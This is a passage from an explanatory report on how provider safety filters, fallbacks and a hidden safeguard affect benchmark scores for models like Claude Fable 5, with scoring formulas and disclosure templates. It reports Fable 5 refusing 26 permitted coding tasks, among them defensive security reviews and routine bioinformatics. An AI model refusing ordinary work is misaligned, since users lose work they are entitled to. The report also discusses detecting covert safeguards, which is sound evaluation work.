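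Hardware could eventually provide stronger evidence. Some recent chips can run a model in a protected area and certify which code and weights they used. When Cai and colleagues tried this with a small Llama model handling 64 requests at once, throughput fell by less than 3%. But the provider would have to offer the certificates, and the evaluator would need a way to check what they cover.

### Why general prompts miss a filter on a few topics

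All these statistical tests compare models only on the prompts that the evaluator sends. If a filter acts only on virology prompts and the test consists of Wikipedia extracts, the API and the trusted copy give the same kinds of answers. The test will flag the API no more often than it flags an unfiltered one, however many extracts the evaluator adds.

A permanent change to a model is easier to detect than a temporary one. Gao and colleagues trained a Llama model on a small set of programming examples and could detect the change from its answers to Wikipedia prompts, because the training had altered the weights used for every answer. If the provider switched on a steering vector or extra weights only for flagged requests, the other answers would not change.

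Randomly chosen ordinary requests don't help much either. Anthropic estimates that 0.03% of traffic is affected, so a random sample of 200 requests has only about a 6% chance (1 − 0.9997²⁰⁰) of including any affected requests. A single altered answer probably wouldn't produce a statistically significant result anyway. The evaluator should therefore build the test from the benchmark's own sensitive questions and analyse each subject separately.

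### What evaluators could have observed

If an evaluator had run a benchmark on training language models through Fable 5's API on launch day, a weakened answer would presumably have arrived with a normal stop reason, Fable 5's name and no record of a fallback. The most likely clue would have been a lower score on those questions than on matched questions about other large computing systems. A Project Glasswing partner could have compared Fable 5 with Mythos 5, but a matching score would have been hard to interpret because Anthropic had lifted the cyber safeguards for those partners and may not have lifted the safeguard affecting these questions.

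Once the visible version was running, the evaluator could have sent the same questions again and noted which ones returned a `frontier_llm` block. If the launch-day scores on those questions were unusually low compared with a control model's, the hidden safeguard would be a plausible explanation. The list would probably include some questions that the hidden safeguard had not affected, because Anthropic had warned that the new version might flag more harmless requests.

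According to Goldman, the backlash began with the paragraph in the system card, not with strange test results. Individual users may have had little chance of noticing a problem. One reader of *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* described being notified of a switch to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a machine-learning paper. The work was good enough that the reader wouldn't have known without the notice that another model had done it.

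## Computing a score when some answers were blocked

An evaluator who knows which answers the filters blocked must still decide how to count them. Suppose a test has 200 questions and the filters block the answers to 50. The requested model gets 120 of the other 150 right, and a fallback model gets 30 of the blocked ones right. The evaluator could truthfully publish a score of 60% by counting the blocked answers as wrong, 75% by counting the fallback model's answers, or 80% by excluding the blocked questions.

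The formulas behind these scores use five counts:

- *N* is the number of items in the test.
- *A* is the number of items that the requested model answered, rightly or wrongly.
- *B* is the number of items that the deployed system blocked.
- *C* is the number of items that the requested model answered correctly.
- *F* is the number of blocked items that a fallback model answered correctly.

Every item is either answered or blocked, so *N* = *A* + *B*. Model refusals count in *A* as wrong answers, because the underlying model wrote them. Transport errors belong in neither group, and the evaluator should rerun those items before calculating the score. For long tasks, *B* is the number of tasks with at least one block.

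| Score | Formula | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict score | *C*/*N* | How often a user without fallback gets a correct answer | 60% |
| Answered-only score | *C*/*A* | How well the requested model does on the questions its filters let through | 80% |
| Blended score | (*C* + *F*)/*N* | How often a user with fallback gets a correct answer, from either model | 75% |
| Bounds | *C*/*N* to (*C* + *B*)/*N* | The range that must contain the underlying model's score | 60% to 85% |

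The lower bound assumes that the underlying model would have failed all 50 blocked questions, and the upper bound assumes that it would have got them all right. The answered-only and blended scores always fall between the two. The width of the range equals the block rate, *B*/*N*. A longer test reduces random error, but the range stays 25 points wide if the filters still block a quarter of the questions.

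The bounds hold only if the evaluator has found every intervention. If a provider secretly weakens an answer, the evaluator will count the item as answered and probably mark it wrong, so the underlying model's true score could be above the upper bound.

### Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond

Vals AI tested Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA. The model scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions, and 55.56% when Vals AI counted every refusal as a failure. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, counting refusals this way moved the model from second place to 94th. On the September leaderboard in Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), 55.56% would rank below Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024.

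These two percentages are enough to estimate how many answers the filters blocked. The calculation below is not from Vals AI, and it assumes that both scores come from the same run.

1. Vals AI asks each question in two ways, once by itself and once after five worked examples, which makes *N* = 2 × 198 = 396 responses. The published score supports this. No whole number of correct answers out of 198 gives 93.18%, but 369 out of 396 does.
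2. The strict score gives *C* = 55.56% of 396 = 220.
3. The blended score gives *C* + *F* = 369, so *F* = 369 − 220 = 149.
4. *B* is smallest if Opus 4.8 answered every blocked question correctly. Then *B* = 149, a block rate of 149/396 = 37.6%.
5. *B* is largest if Fable 5 made no mistakes, so that all 396 − 369 = 27 wrong answers came from Opus 4.8. Then *B* = 149 + 27 = 176, a block rate of 176/396 = 44.4%.
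6. *A* is therefore between 396 − 176 = 220 and 396 − 149 = 247. The answered-only score is between 220/247 = 89.1% and 220/220 = 100%.

The underlying model's score could be anywhere from 55.6% to at least 93.2%, or up to 100% if the filters blocked 176 answers. The low end is too pessimistic because GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would get about a quarter of the blocked questions right. With 149 blocks, that raises the low end to about 65%.

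We can get a single estimate by also assuming that Opus 4.8 was as accurate on the blocked questions as it was when Vals AI tested it alone (92.42%). There would then be about 149/0.9242 = 161 blocked questions, and Fable 5 would have scored 220/235, or about 94%, on the questions it answered. But the blocked questions may have been easier or harder than the rest.

Vals AI gives a standard error of 1.94 points for the 93.18% score. A standard error measures how much a score would typically vary by chance, and Vals AI's *Methodology* notes that its standard errors don't cover differences in deployment settings. The strict and blended scores differ by 37.6 points, about 19 times the standard error.

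The worked examples may have caused some of the blocks. They include a question on inherited cancer, one on mitochondrial proteins and two on chemistry. An input classifier reads the whole prompt, so it could block a physics question because of the biology examples that precede it. It can't have blocked every prompt with examples, since that would mean 198 blocks and there were at most 176. Comparing the block rates for prompts with and without examples would show whether the examples affected blocking.

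### How an average hides the loss

Counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's overall score on the Vals Index by only 0.22 points, from 75.14% with fallback to 74.92%. The same change lowered its GPQA Diamond score by 37.6 points.

According to Vals AI's *Vals Index* (2026), the index covered finance, coding, legal and tax work as of November. Filters for biology and chemistry have little to block in those fields. They hardly matter for an accountant's work, but a reader who saw only the two index scores would wrongly conclude the same about a chemist's.

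An index that included a heavily filtered test would also reflect only a small part of the loss. If GPQA Diamond were one of ten equally weighted tests and the other nine had no blocks, a drop of 37.6 points on GPQA would lower the average by less than four points.

Vals AI published Fable 5.1's scores on two benchmarks and the number of tasks with a fallback on each, so the other scores can be calculated exactly. The table compares them with Fable 5's GPQA result.

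| | GPQA Diamond (Fable 5) | Terminal-Bench 2.1 (Fable 5.1) | SRE Bench (Fable 5.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items (*N*) | 396 | 267 | 262 |
| Blocked (*B*) | 149 to 176 | 23 | 195 |
| Strict score | 55.6% | 79.0% | 10.7% |
| Answered-only score | 89.1% to 100% | 86.5% | 41.8% |
| Blended score | 93.2% | 85.0% | 22.9% |
| Upper bound | 93.2% to 100% | 87.6% | 85.1% |

On Terminal-Bench, the underlying model's score must be between 79.0% and 87.6%, which is narrow enough to be useful. On SRE Bench, it could be anywhere from 10.7% to 85.1%. The blended score of 22.9% fairly describes what a customer with fallback gets, but it provides very little information about Fable 5.1's own ability.

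Fable 5.1's score on the Vals Index fell from 67.87% to 66.85%. There were a few fallbacks even in legal work. Its score on Vals AI's Legal Research Bench fell from 55.29% to 54.33%, a difference of about two tasks if the benchmark has 208 tasks, the size that best fits both percentages.

### Why dropping blocked questions biases the score

The answered-only score leaves out the blocked questions. It can be wrong, even though it seems fair to leave out questions the model never had a chance to answer. A short calculation shows when this happens.

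Let *a* be the answered-only score, and let *b* be the share of the blocked questions that the underlying model would have got right. Its true score on the whole test is

*S* = (*A* · *a* + *B* · *b*) / *N*

Subtracting this from *a*, and using *N* = *A* + *B*, gives

*a* − *S* = (*B*/*N*) · (*a* − *b*)

Dropping blocked questions from the score causes an error equal to the block rate multiplied by the gap between the model's accuracy on the answered questions and its accuracy on the blocked ones. The gap would be zero on average if a filter blocked questions at random, but safety filters block them by subject, and a model is rarely equally good at every subject.

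Suppose a test has 60 physics questions and 40 chemistry questions. Without filters, the model would get 54 of the physics questions right (90%) and 24 of the chemistry questions (60%), for a true score of 78%. A filter then blocks 30 chemistry questions, and the model gets 6 of the other 10 right. Its score on the 70 questions it answered is (54 + 6)/70, or about 86%. This is about eight points too high because the remaining questions are mostly physics.

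If the model were better at chemistry than at physics, the score on only the answered questions would be too low. An evaluator can't tell from that score alone whether it is too high or too low.

Filters can distort a comparison between two models even when they block very few tasks. *Claude Fable 5 vs Opus 4.8* (Fortuin and Fernandez, 2026) tested both models as coding agents. Fable 5 refused 26 tasks, all of which Opus 4.8 completed, and the paper excluded those tasks from its comparison. On the 917 tasks that both models completed, Fable 5 averaged 92.9 out of 100 and Opus 4.8 averaged 92.0.

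Counting the 26 refusals as zeros would lower Fable 5's average to 92.9 × 917/943, or about 90.3. Opus 4.8 would then lead by 1.7 points, assuming it did about as well on those tasks as on the others. Nine refusals, or about 1% of the tasks, would have been enough to erase Fable 5's lead.

Whether the exclusion was right depends on the purpose of the comparison. The underlying model's average must lie between 90.3 and 93.1, so the exclusion makes little difference to an estimate of its ability. But a company choosing a coding agent without fallback should count the refused tasks, because it would get no work from Fable 5 on them. Those tasks included four defensive security reviews and five routine bioinformatics tasks. Fortuin and Fernandez disclosed the exclusion and discussed it at length, so readers can do this calculation themselves.

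They also ran the test the day before Anthropic replaced its hidden safeguard on AI development work. They point out that this safeguard produced no refusals, so any answers it weakened are among the 917 scored tasks.

### Reweighting by subject

The obvious correction is to calculate the score for each subject separately and combine the subjects in their original proportions. In the physics and chemistry example, the model got 90% of the answered physics questions and 60% of the answered chemistry questions right. Physics made up 60% of the original test and chemistry 40%, so the reweighted score is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% = 78%, which is the true score.

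Reweighting works here because the 10 chemistry questions that got through were typical of all 40. Suppose instead that the filter lets through the 10 easiest, and the model gets 9 of them right but would have got only 15 of the 30 blocked questions right. Its true score is still 78%, but the reweighted score is now 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 90% = 90%, the same as the answered-only score of 63/70.

Within a subject, filters probably block questions at different rates depending on difficulty. Anthropic's 2025 classifiers blocked a far larger share of the hard GPQA chemistry questions than of the easier MMLU ones. The pattern can also reverse, since several of the few EnigmaForge puzzles that Fable 5.1 answered were among the hardest. Dividing chemistry into narrower topics or difficulty levels helps if each group still has enough answered questions.

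Filters often leave too few answered questions in a subject for reweighting to be reliable. With only 10 answered chemistry questions and an accuracy of 60%, the standard error for chemistry is √(0.6 × 0.4/10), or about 15 points. Chemistry is 40% of the test, so this alone gives the total score a standard error of about 6 points. If the filter blocks every question in a subject, as it did with the school biology questions sent to Fable 5, there are no answers to reweight.

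Benchmarks of long tasks have few items even before a filter blocks any. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* lists 122 public tasks, 12 of them in the life sciences. If a filter blocked 10 of those, the life sciences score would depend on the remaining two.

### Imputing from a related model

*Imputing* means filling in a missing result with an estimate. An evaluator can run another model on the blocked questions and use its results to estimate what the requested model would have done.

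The blended score is a crude version of this, since it replaces each missing Fable 5 answer with an Opus 4.8 answer. It probably underestimates Fable 5's ability wherever Fable 5 is the better model.

A more careful method also uses the questions that both models answered. In the example where the filter lets through the easiest chemistry questions, suppose an unfiltered older model answers 8 of those 10 correctly and 12 (40%) of the 30 blocked ones. The new model got 9 of the 10 right, so it was 10 percentage points better. If it were also 10 points better on the blocked questions, it would get 50% of them right, or 15. The estimated total is (54 + 9 + 15)/100 = 78%, which matches the true score even though reweighting failed.

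The method works well for Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond. When Vals AI tested Opus 4.8 alone, the model answered 366 of the 396 prompts correctly. If it got 149 of the blocked prompts right in both runs, it got 366 − 149 = 217 of the others right. Fable 5 got 220 of the others right, only three more, so it would probably have scored between 93% and 94% without filters. Almost any strong recent model would give a similar estimate, because so many score near the top of the benchmark that Vals AI has stopped running it on new models.

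Tests of dangerous abilities are a much harder case. Suppose an older model solves 10% of a set of exploit-writing tasks, and the filter blocks the new model on every task. Filling in 10% for the new model assumes it is no better at writing exploits, and without any answered tasks, evaluators can't measure the difference. The provider may have added the filter because the new model is much better at writing exploits. Anthropic gave a similar reason for Fable 5's broad biology filter.

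A gap measured on harmless questions doesn't solve this problem, because a model can improve by two points on general programming and by 40 on writing exploits. Imputing from several related models at least shows how much the estimate depends on the choice of model. If the estimates are far apart, publishing the bounds is more honest.

### What evaluators published for Fable 5

Artificial Analysis published scores that include a fallback model's answers. It gave Fable 5 64.9 on its Intelligence Index, which combines 10 tests, and disclosed that Opus 4.8 had answered about 8% of the tasks instead. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult expert questions, Fable 5 scored 53%, with fallback on 9% of the questions.

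Disclosing the block rate along with the blended score helps, but the range of possible scores for the underlying model is still twice as wide as the block rate. If Opus 4.8 got all the blocked questions on Humanity's Last Exam wrong, Fable 5's own correct answers make up the full 53%, and its upper bound is 53 + 9 = 62%. If Opus 4.8 got them all right, Fable 5's strict score is 53 − 9 = 44%. So the underlying model's score is between 44% and 62%. Publishing the strict score as well would cut that range to 9 points.

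Fable 5 would very likely still lead Opus 4.8 on this test under strict scoring. Opus 4.8 was more than 7 points behind, so it would have to get more than 7/9, or 78%, of the blocked questions right for the lead to disappear. It got less than 46% right on the whole test.

First place on the overall index is less certain. Fable 5 was about 5 points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the closest model from another company. In a simple average of correct answers, counting the fallbacks as failures would erase that lead if Opus 4.8 had answered more than 5/8 of them (about 63%) correctly. This is only a rough check, because one of the tests in the real index uses a rating based on comparisons between models.

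The index also includes AA-Omniscience, which measures hallucination as well as knowledge. Tests of this kind often deduct marks for wrong answers. When they do, counting a block as zero doesn't give the lowest possible score. Suppose a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one loses a point. A model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and the filter blocks 20. Its score is 60 − 20 = 40, but without the filter it could have scored anywhere from 20 to 60.

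Because Vals AI published both scores, readers can work out much more, as the GPQA calculation shows. For Fable 5.1, it also reported the number of fallbacks on some tests, which removes the remaining uncertainty about *B*. Any evaluator could do the same by publishing *N*, *B*, *C* and *F* for each benchmark.

Agents' Last Exam separated the tasks by which model had done the work. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 completed alone, 17.6% on tasks diverted to Opus 4.8, and 22.0% for the composite. These rates fit a diverted share of about 15%, not the reported refusal rate of 35%. Rounding doesn't explain the mismatch, since it could only put the share between about 13% and 17%.

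*Claude’s Benchmark Problems* doesn't define "refused" or "diverted" precisely. Snorkel AI's page for the later version defines a pass as a fully completed task, but has no category for diverted tasks and no result for Fable 5. The team may have left some refused tasks out of the composite. If Fable 5 completed 65% of all tasks alone, Opus 4.8 took over on 12% and the team excluded the other 23%, the composite would be 22.0%. The refusal rate could also come from a different set of tasks.

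The share of tasks blocked affects any estimate of Fable 5's ability. With 15% blocked, the bounds are about 19% and 35%. With 35% blocked, they are about 15% and 50%.

The article also gives two pass rates for GPT-5.5, 23.8% next to Fable 5's result on the tasks it completed alone and 24.0% next to the composite. If these rates cover the same two sets of tasks, GPT-5.5 must have passed about 24% or 25% of the diverted tasks. Those tasks were then no harder for it than the others, and 17.6% would be a poor guide to what Fable 5 could have done on them. The article doesn't confirm that the sets match, but evaluators could check this directly in their own tests by scoring a third model separately on the answered and blocked tasks.

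### When a block counts as an answer

In some tests, an evaluator can treat a blocked response as an answer. Sharshar, Elgendy and colleagues (2026), in *Harm or Humor*, asked models to label jokes in English and Arabic as harmful or safe. When a provider's API returned an empty or blocked response, they recorded the model's label as "harmful".

Counting a block as an answer of "harmful" is understandable, since a safety filter that blocks a joke has in a sense classified it as harmful. But the block is then scored as correct if the joke is harmful and wrong if it is safe, whatever the underlying model would have said, so the resulting score is neither strict nor answered-only.

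Blocks were too rare to matter much in this study. The highest rate was 0.5%, for Google's Gemini 3 Pro on videos. But the paper is inconsistent about their effect. The main text gives stricter safeguards as one reason Gemini 3 Pro scored lower than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, while an appendix concludes that blocks did not materially affect the overall results.

The numbers support the appendix. The API blocked 18 of Gemini 3 Pro's 6,005 images, which could change its accuracy by at most 0.3 points across the whole image set. Its accuracy was 5.1 points lower than the older model's on English images and 13.8 points lower on Arabic ones. Its detection rates for harmful images were also 19 to 25 points lower, even though counting blocks as "harmful" can only raise a detection rate.

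Under the same rule, a system whose filter blocked every video would score 86% for accuracy without labelling any, because 1,037 of the 1,202 videos are harmful. GPT-5 Pro, the best model in the video test, scored 69.4%. Recording "no answer" as a third outcome would prevent blocked videos from counting as correct answers.

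## Adjustable safety settings and what published scores disclose

Several platforms let customers choose how sensitive some safety filters are, and some customers can apply for looser filtering. Two evaluators can therefore test the same model with different filtering, and readers will know this only if the evaluators report their settings.

### Gemini's adjustable and fixed filters

Google's *Safety settings* lists five categories of content that customers of the Gemini API can filter: harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content, dangerous content and jailbreaks. Google's classifiers rate the probability that a text is unsafe as negligible, low, medium or high. For each category, customers can turn the filter off or choose low, medium or high as the lowest rating it blocks.

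For Gemini 2.5 and later models, the adjustable filters are off by default, so they shouldn't block any answers in a test unless someone has turned them on, which could easily happen by accident. A Python example in Google's *Safety and content filters*, a guide for business customers, sets four categories to the strictest threshold, and an evaluator who copies the code will copy the threshold too. The same guide lists the default as off in one place and as medium and above in another, so it is safer to set every category explicitly.

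According to Google's *Understand and configure safety settings*, all Gemini models have built-in protections, which customers can't change or disable, against severe harms such as child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons. Most tests of dangerous abilities are about cyberattacks or weapons. A paper could truthfully report "safety filters: off" for a Gemini model even though the built-in protections blocked part of its exploit-writing test.

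The same threshold can also block different answers depending on where a customer sets it. By default, the business version of the API blocks a text if either the probability that it is harmful or the severity of the harm reaches the threshold. The settings in the Google Cloud console use only the probability. In one of Google's example responses, hate speech is rated negligible for probability but low for severity. At the strictest threshold, the API's default method would block an answer on that rating alone, but the console setting would not.

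Google also reports blocks differently across interfaces. In the newer Interactions API, a block causes an HTTP 400 error. Google's guide for app developers still describes finish reasons and block reasons, like those in the 2025 documentation. If an evaluator moves a harness to the newer interface, blocked questions that used to score zero could drop out of the test as errors.

### Azure, Bedrock and Mistral

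On Microsoft's Azure, the adjustable filters cover hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, they block medium- and high-severity content in both prompts and answers by default. Any customer can make them stricter or relax them to block only high-severity content, but turning them off requires Microsoft's approval. In its documentation for the older version of its Foundry portal, Microsoft says that only "managed customers" can apply and that nobody can currently become one. Under those terms, only a laboratory that already has this status could get the filters turned off.

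None of the four categories covers biology or cybersecurity, but the filters could still affect ordinary exams. Microsoft classifies historical references to genocide and the Holocaust as medium-severity violence, even when the text doesn't endorse them, so the default setting could block some history questions. The strictest setting would also block low-severity sexual content, and Microsoft's examples of that include medical prescriptions and diagnosis. Microsoft trained and tested these classifiers in eight languages and warns that false-positive rates may vary in others, so a translated benchmark could have a different block rate from the original.

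Azure also has a filter, on by default, for code that matches public repositories. It could block correct answers on a programming benchmark with well-known solutions.

An evaluator can choose a different Azure filter for each request unless the request contains an image, in which case Azure uses the default filter. In a benchmark with both text and image questions, the evaluator's chosen setting might therefore apply only to the text questions. If an agent on Azure has its own filter settings, Microsoft applies those instead of the underlying model's settings, so the same model could be filtered at one threshold when tested directly and another when tested as an agent.

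Amazon's cloud platform, Bedrock, has a similar system called Guardrails, with filters for six categories: hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct and prompt attacks. Each filter has a strength of none, low, medium or high. AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* says that "high" is the strictest because it blocks anything the classifier considers harmful with even low confidence. On Azure, a threshold of "high" blocks only the most severe content, which makes it the most lenient setting short of off. Some of Microsoft's newer pages call the "low" threshold the least restrictive, although it flags the most content. A reader who sees only "filters set to high" can't tell whether the filters were strict or lenient. Listing the levels that the filter blocked is clearer.

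Mistral, a French AI company, lets customers add filters to individual requests or to an agent. Mistral's *Moderation & Guardrailing* lists 11 categories, each with a threshold between 0 and 1. The filters check only the input, and a block returns a 403 error that names the categories responsible. Three categories cover detailed medical, financial and legal advice, so an evaluator who copies filter settings from a customer-service application could block professional exam questions. Customers can also choose to block requests when the classifier fails. With that setting, an outage during a test would block questions regardless of their content, though Mistral gives these blocks a separate error message.

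An older Mistral setting, `safe_prompt`, adds a system prompt to the request, according to Mistral's *Safe Prompt*, which now advises against using the setting. The added instructions may change the model's answers. Any extra refusals come from the model, so they won't appear in a count of blocks.

| Platform | Adjustable categories | Starting point | Strictest setting | Limits on what the customer can change |
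|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini API | 5 | Off for Gemini 2.5 and later | Low and above | Built-in protections always on |
| Azure | 4, plus separate filters for jailbreaks and copied material | Blocks medium and high severity | "Low" | Approval needed to turn the four main filters off |
| Bedrock Guardrails | 6 | Customer chooses | "High" | Not specified |
| Mistral | 11 | Customer adds filters | Threshold near 0 | Filters check input only |

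### Rating answers without blocking them

Some platforms can rate content without blocking it. Google calls this setting `BLOCK_NONE`, Azure calls it "annotate only", and AWS's *Block harmful words and conversations with content filters* calls it "Detect (no action)". This setting is more useful to an evaluator than turning a filter off, because Google returns no ratings when a filter is off.

Suppose an evaluator runs 100 chemistry questions this way, and the classifier rates 80 answers as negligible, 12 as low, 6 as medium and 2 as high. From this one test, the evaluator can work out that the filter would have blocked 2% of the answers at the most lenient threshold, 8% at the middle one and 20% at the strictest. They can also check how many of those answers were correct.

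The method gives no information about filters that the customer can't adjust. It also works less well for long tasks, because a real block partway through would have changed what followed. Not everyone can use it, because Azure requires approval for it and Google restricts `BLOCK_NONE` for some business customers.

### Verified access for biology and security work

For the biology and cybersecurity filters at OpenAI and Anthropic, customers who want looser filtering have to apply for it.

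OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers vetted institutions with service agreements a less restricted version of the company's services. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can make beneficial research difficult for some scientists. Its application form for biology research lists approved uses that include biosecurity, regulatory work and supervised scientific education. OpenAI also asks applicants which security controls they have, such as channels for reporting misconduct, background checks and a named person responsible for insider threats. A three-person evaluation group probably lacks some of these controls, though a university or drug company may already have them all.

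OpenAI launched a separate programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, as a pilot in February 2026. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*, individuals can verify their identity, companies can request access for a team, and customers already in the programme can apply for further tiers. Some models need separate approval. For example, OpenAI warns that a contract doesn't guarantee access to GPT-5.5-Cyber.

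OpenAI prohibits users approved for trusted access from stealing data, creating malware or testing systems without authorisation, and its help page has advice for those who continue to see cyber safety messages. Tests run with trusted access may therefore still be filtered, so the evaluator still has to count blocks.

OpenAI also tells companies to use an organisation or workspace reserved for internal security work, not one that serves their customers. A testing company with both kinds would have API keys with different levels of filtering. If its harness used the wrong key, the test would run behind the standard filters with no obvious sign of the mistake, so the log should record which organisation sent each request.

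When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September 2026, it announced a programme, developed with the US government, that gives scientists access to the advanced biology abilities of Mythos 5.1. It expected to open enrolment "soon". This is probably the scheme that IntuitionLabs calls the Life Sciences Verification Program and describes as invite-only. IntuitionLabs also quotes Anthropic as saying that Mythos 5.1 has the same limits on dual-use biology as Mythos 5. A biology score labelled "Mythos 5.1" could come from an account with or without those limits.

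Account terms can also affect which questions an evaluator is willing to send. The ARC Prize Foundation withheld its private questions from Fable 5 over data retention. Eligible customers can use Fable 5.1 without any data retention, which might remove that objection.

### How two honest laboratories get different scores

Suppose two laboratories run the same 200 cybersecurity questions on the same model, which would get 150 right (75%) without any filters.

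The first tester is a university group with a standard account. The filters block 60 of its 200 questions, and the model answers 110 of the rest correctly, for a strict score of 55%. The second is a security company with verified access. The filters block 10 of its 200 questions, and the model answers 145 of the rest correctly, for a strict score of 72.5%. If the university group had turned on fallback and the substitute model had answered 30 of the 60 blocked questions correctly, the group would have published a score of 70%.

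Both laboratories used the model's correct name, the same questions and the same answer key. Each could repeat its test and get about the same score, which would make its own result look reliable. Neither could explain the gap from its own data, but comparing the two block rates would quickly show the likely cause. Without that comparison, a reader might assume that the security company wrote better prompts or that the university group made a mistake.

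### What seven publications disclosed

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* sorts the evaluations of Fable 5 into "pure" tests, in which the evaluator tried to keep Opus 4.8 from influencing the result, and "practical" tests, which included refusals and fallbacks. Readers can't tell from a model name alone which kind of test produced a score.

The table compares seven publications from 2026, but it can't show how common disclosure is because they are not a random sample. All seven reported blocks or fallbacks in some form, and an evaluator who never noticed any blocks would have had nothing to report. Six of the seven involve a Claude Fable model, whose filters attracted unusual attention.

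| Publication | Reported amount of intervention | How the score treats blocked items |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis, Fable 5 (June) | About 8% of tasks | Counts Opus 4.8's answers |
| Artificial Analysis, Fable 5.1 (September) | About 4% of output tokens | Counts answers from Opus 4.8 or Opus 5 |
| Vals AI, Fable 5.1 | Number of tasks with a fallback, on some tests | Published both with fallback answers and with them as failures |
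| Anthropic's June system card, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 93 of 445 attempts | Counts Opus 4.8's work |
| Eisner, logic puzzles | Number of blocked puzzles for each model | Zero in the main average |
| Fortuin and Fernandez, coding agents | 26 tasks | Left out |
| Sharshar and colleagues, jokes | Block rates, at most 0.5% | Counts as the answer "harmful" |

Evaluators either replaced a blocked item with another model's answer or counted it as a failure, a missing result or an answer of "harmful". Vals AI reported scores using two of these methods. Its approach is the most useful to readers, because someone choosing a product can use the score with fallback, and someone estimating the underlying model's ability can use both scores.

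Artificial Analysis includes the fallback in the model's label, listing Fable 5 on its page as "Claude Fable 5 (Max, Opus 4.8 Fallback)", where "Max" is the reasoning setting. Anyone who copies the whole label into another table keeps the warning that a second model wrote some of the answers.

For the newer model, Artificial Analysis uses labels such as "Claude Fable 5.1 (Max, Default Fallback)". These labels are less informative because Anthropic chooses the default and can change it. The launch post names the two possible substitutes, but someone who sees only the chart label wouldn't know what they are.

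Artificial Analysis's two launch posts also measure fallback differently, as a share of tasks for Fable 5 and a share of output tokens for Fable 5.1, so the drop from 8% to 4% doesn't show that the filters intervened half as often. Suppose an index has 90 long tasks that take 10,000 tokens each and 10 short science questions that take 4,000 each. If every science question goes to the fallback model, that model answers 10% of the tasks but writes about 4% of the tokens. The share of tasks is the better figure to publish, since most benchmarks score tasks.

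Each test also needs its own block or fallback rate, because an index-wide figure can hide large differences between tests. Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 fell back on 2% of tasks in GDPval-AA, a test of office and other professional work. In Vals AI's run of GPQA Diamond, the block rate was at least 37%.

The date on a published result doesn't always show when the test was run. Artificial Analysis dates its posts, but it tested both Fable models before their release, so the filters might have changed between the tests and the posts. Readers of Fortuin and Fernandez's paper, by contrast, can tell that Anthropic's hidden safeguard was still in use during the test.

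Scores also depend on the version of the index. Fable 5 scored 64.9 in the June post but 62 in the September one, where Fable 5.1 scored 66. Artificial Analysis described the new model as four points better, but the gain over the June score would be about one point. On a later page, Fable 5.1's top score is 50. Artificial Analysis probably revised the index, and anyone who compares scores from different months could mistake the revision for a change in the models or their filters.

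### Reporting standards

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted guidance, NIST AI 800-2, on benchmark tests of language models. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST's call for comments, describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations as "only beginning to emerge". The comment period for the first draft closed on March 31, 2026, ten weeks before Anthropic released Fable 5.

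The draft's practices are voluntary. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) summarises them in three stages: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. Evaluators have to make decisions about safety filters at each stage. Before the test, they decide whether to measure the underlying model or the deployed system. During it, they choose an account, filter settings and a fallback rule. Afterwards, they decide how to count the blocks. If they leave the first decision until they have seen the scores, they may be tempted to pick the formula that gives the more interesting result.

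A second NIST publication, AI 800-3, covers the statistics of benchmark results. NIST's *New Report* lists three common problems in how evaluators analyse and report these results: implicit assumptions, confusion between different notions of performance, and poor estimates of uncertainty. Blocks can cause all three. An evaluator might drop blocked questions without stating the assumptions behind that choice, publish a blended score under a single model's name, or give a margin of error that ignores the blocks.

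NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, published a best-practice document for evaluations in July. The document doesn't cover the interpretation of results or tests of safeguards, including automated tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests. Leaving out safeguard tests makes sense in a document about other kinds of evaluation, but evaluators running one of those, such as a chemistry benchmark, may still have to deal with a hundred blocked answers.

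Researchers have also proposed standard report formats. *EvalCards* (2025) argues that reporting standards for language models haven't kept pace with the field, and compares this to earlier sciences in which poor reporting distorted important discoveries. A standard format with a field for the block rate would prompt evaluators to check for blocks.

### A reporting template

The template below is filled in for an invented test of 300 science questions. The counts by subject let readers see where the filters intervened and reweight the score. Separate rows for blocks and model refusals prevent readers from confusing the two.

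| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Estimate the underlying model's knowledge of laboratory science |
| Requested model | Model X, version of September 14, 2026 |
| Test dates | October 1–2, 2026 |
| Access | Provider's own API, standard account, no verified access |
| Filter settings | All adjustable filters off, built-in filters on |
| Fallback | Model W, on every request |
| Test harness | Version 2.3, streaming off, limit of 16,000 tokens, no retries after a block |
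| Questions (*N*) | 300, with 100 each in biology, chemistry and physics |
| Answered by Model X (*A*) | 240 |
| Model refusals | 5, counted in *A* as wrong |
| Blocked (*B*) | 60 (20%), of which 51 before any output and 9 partway through |
| Blocks by subject | Biology 40, chemistry 17, physics 3 |
| Correct answers from Model X (*C*) | 180, with 42 in biology, 60 in chemistry and 78 in physics |
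| Correct answers from Model W (*F*) | 36 |
| Transport errors | 4, with valid responses after a rerun |
| Strict score | 60% |
| Answered-only score | 75% |
| Blended score | 72% |
| Bounds for the underlying model | 60% to 80% |

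## How scores change with date, cloud platform and test harness

A provider can retrain a safety classifier or move its cut-off without changing the underlying model. The model keeps its name, and the API accepts the same requests as before. So if an evaluator repeats a test a month later and gets a different score, the filter may have changed rather than the model.

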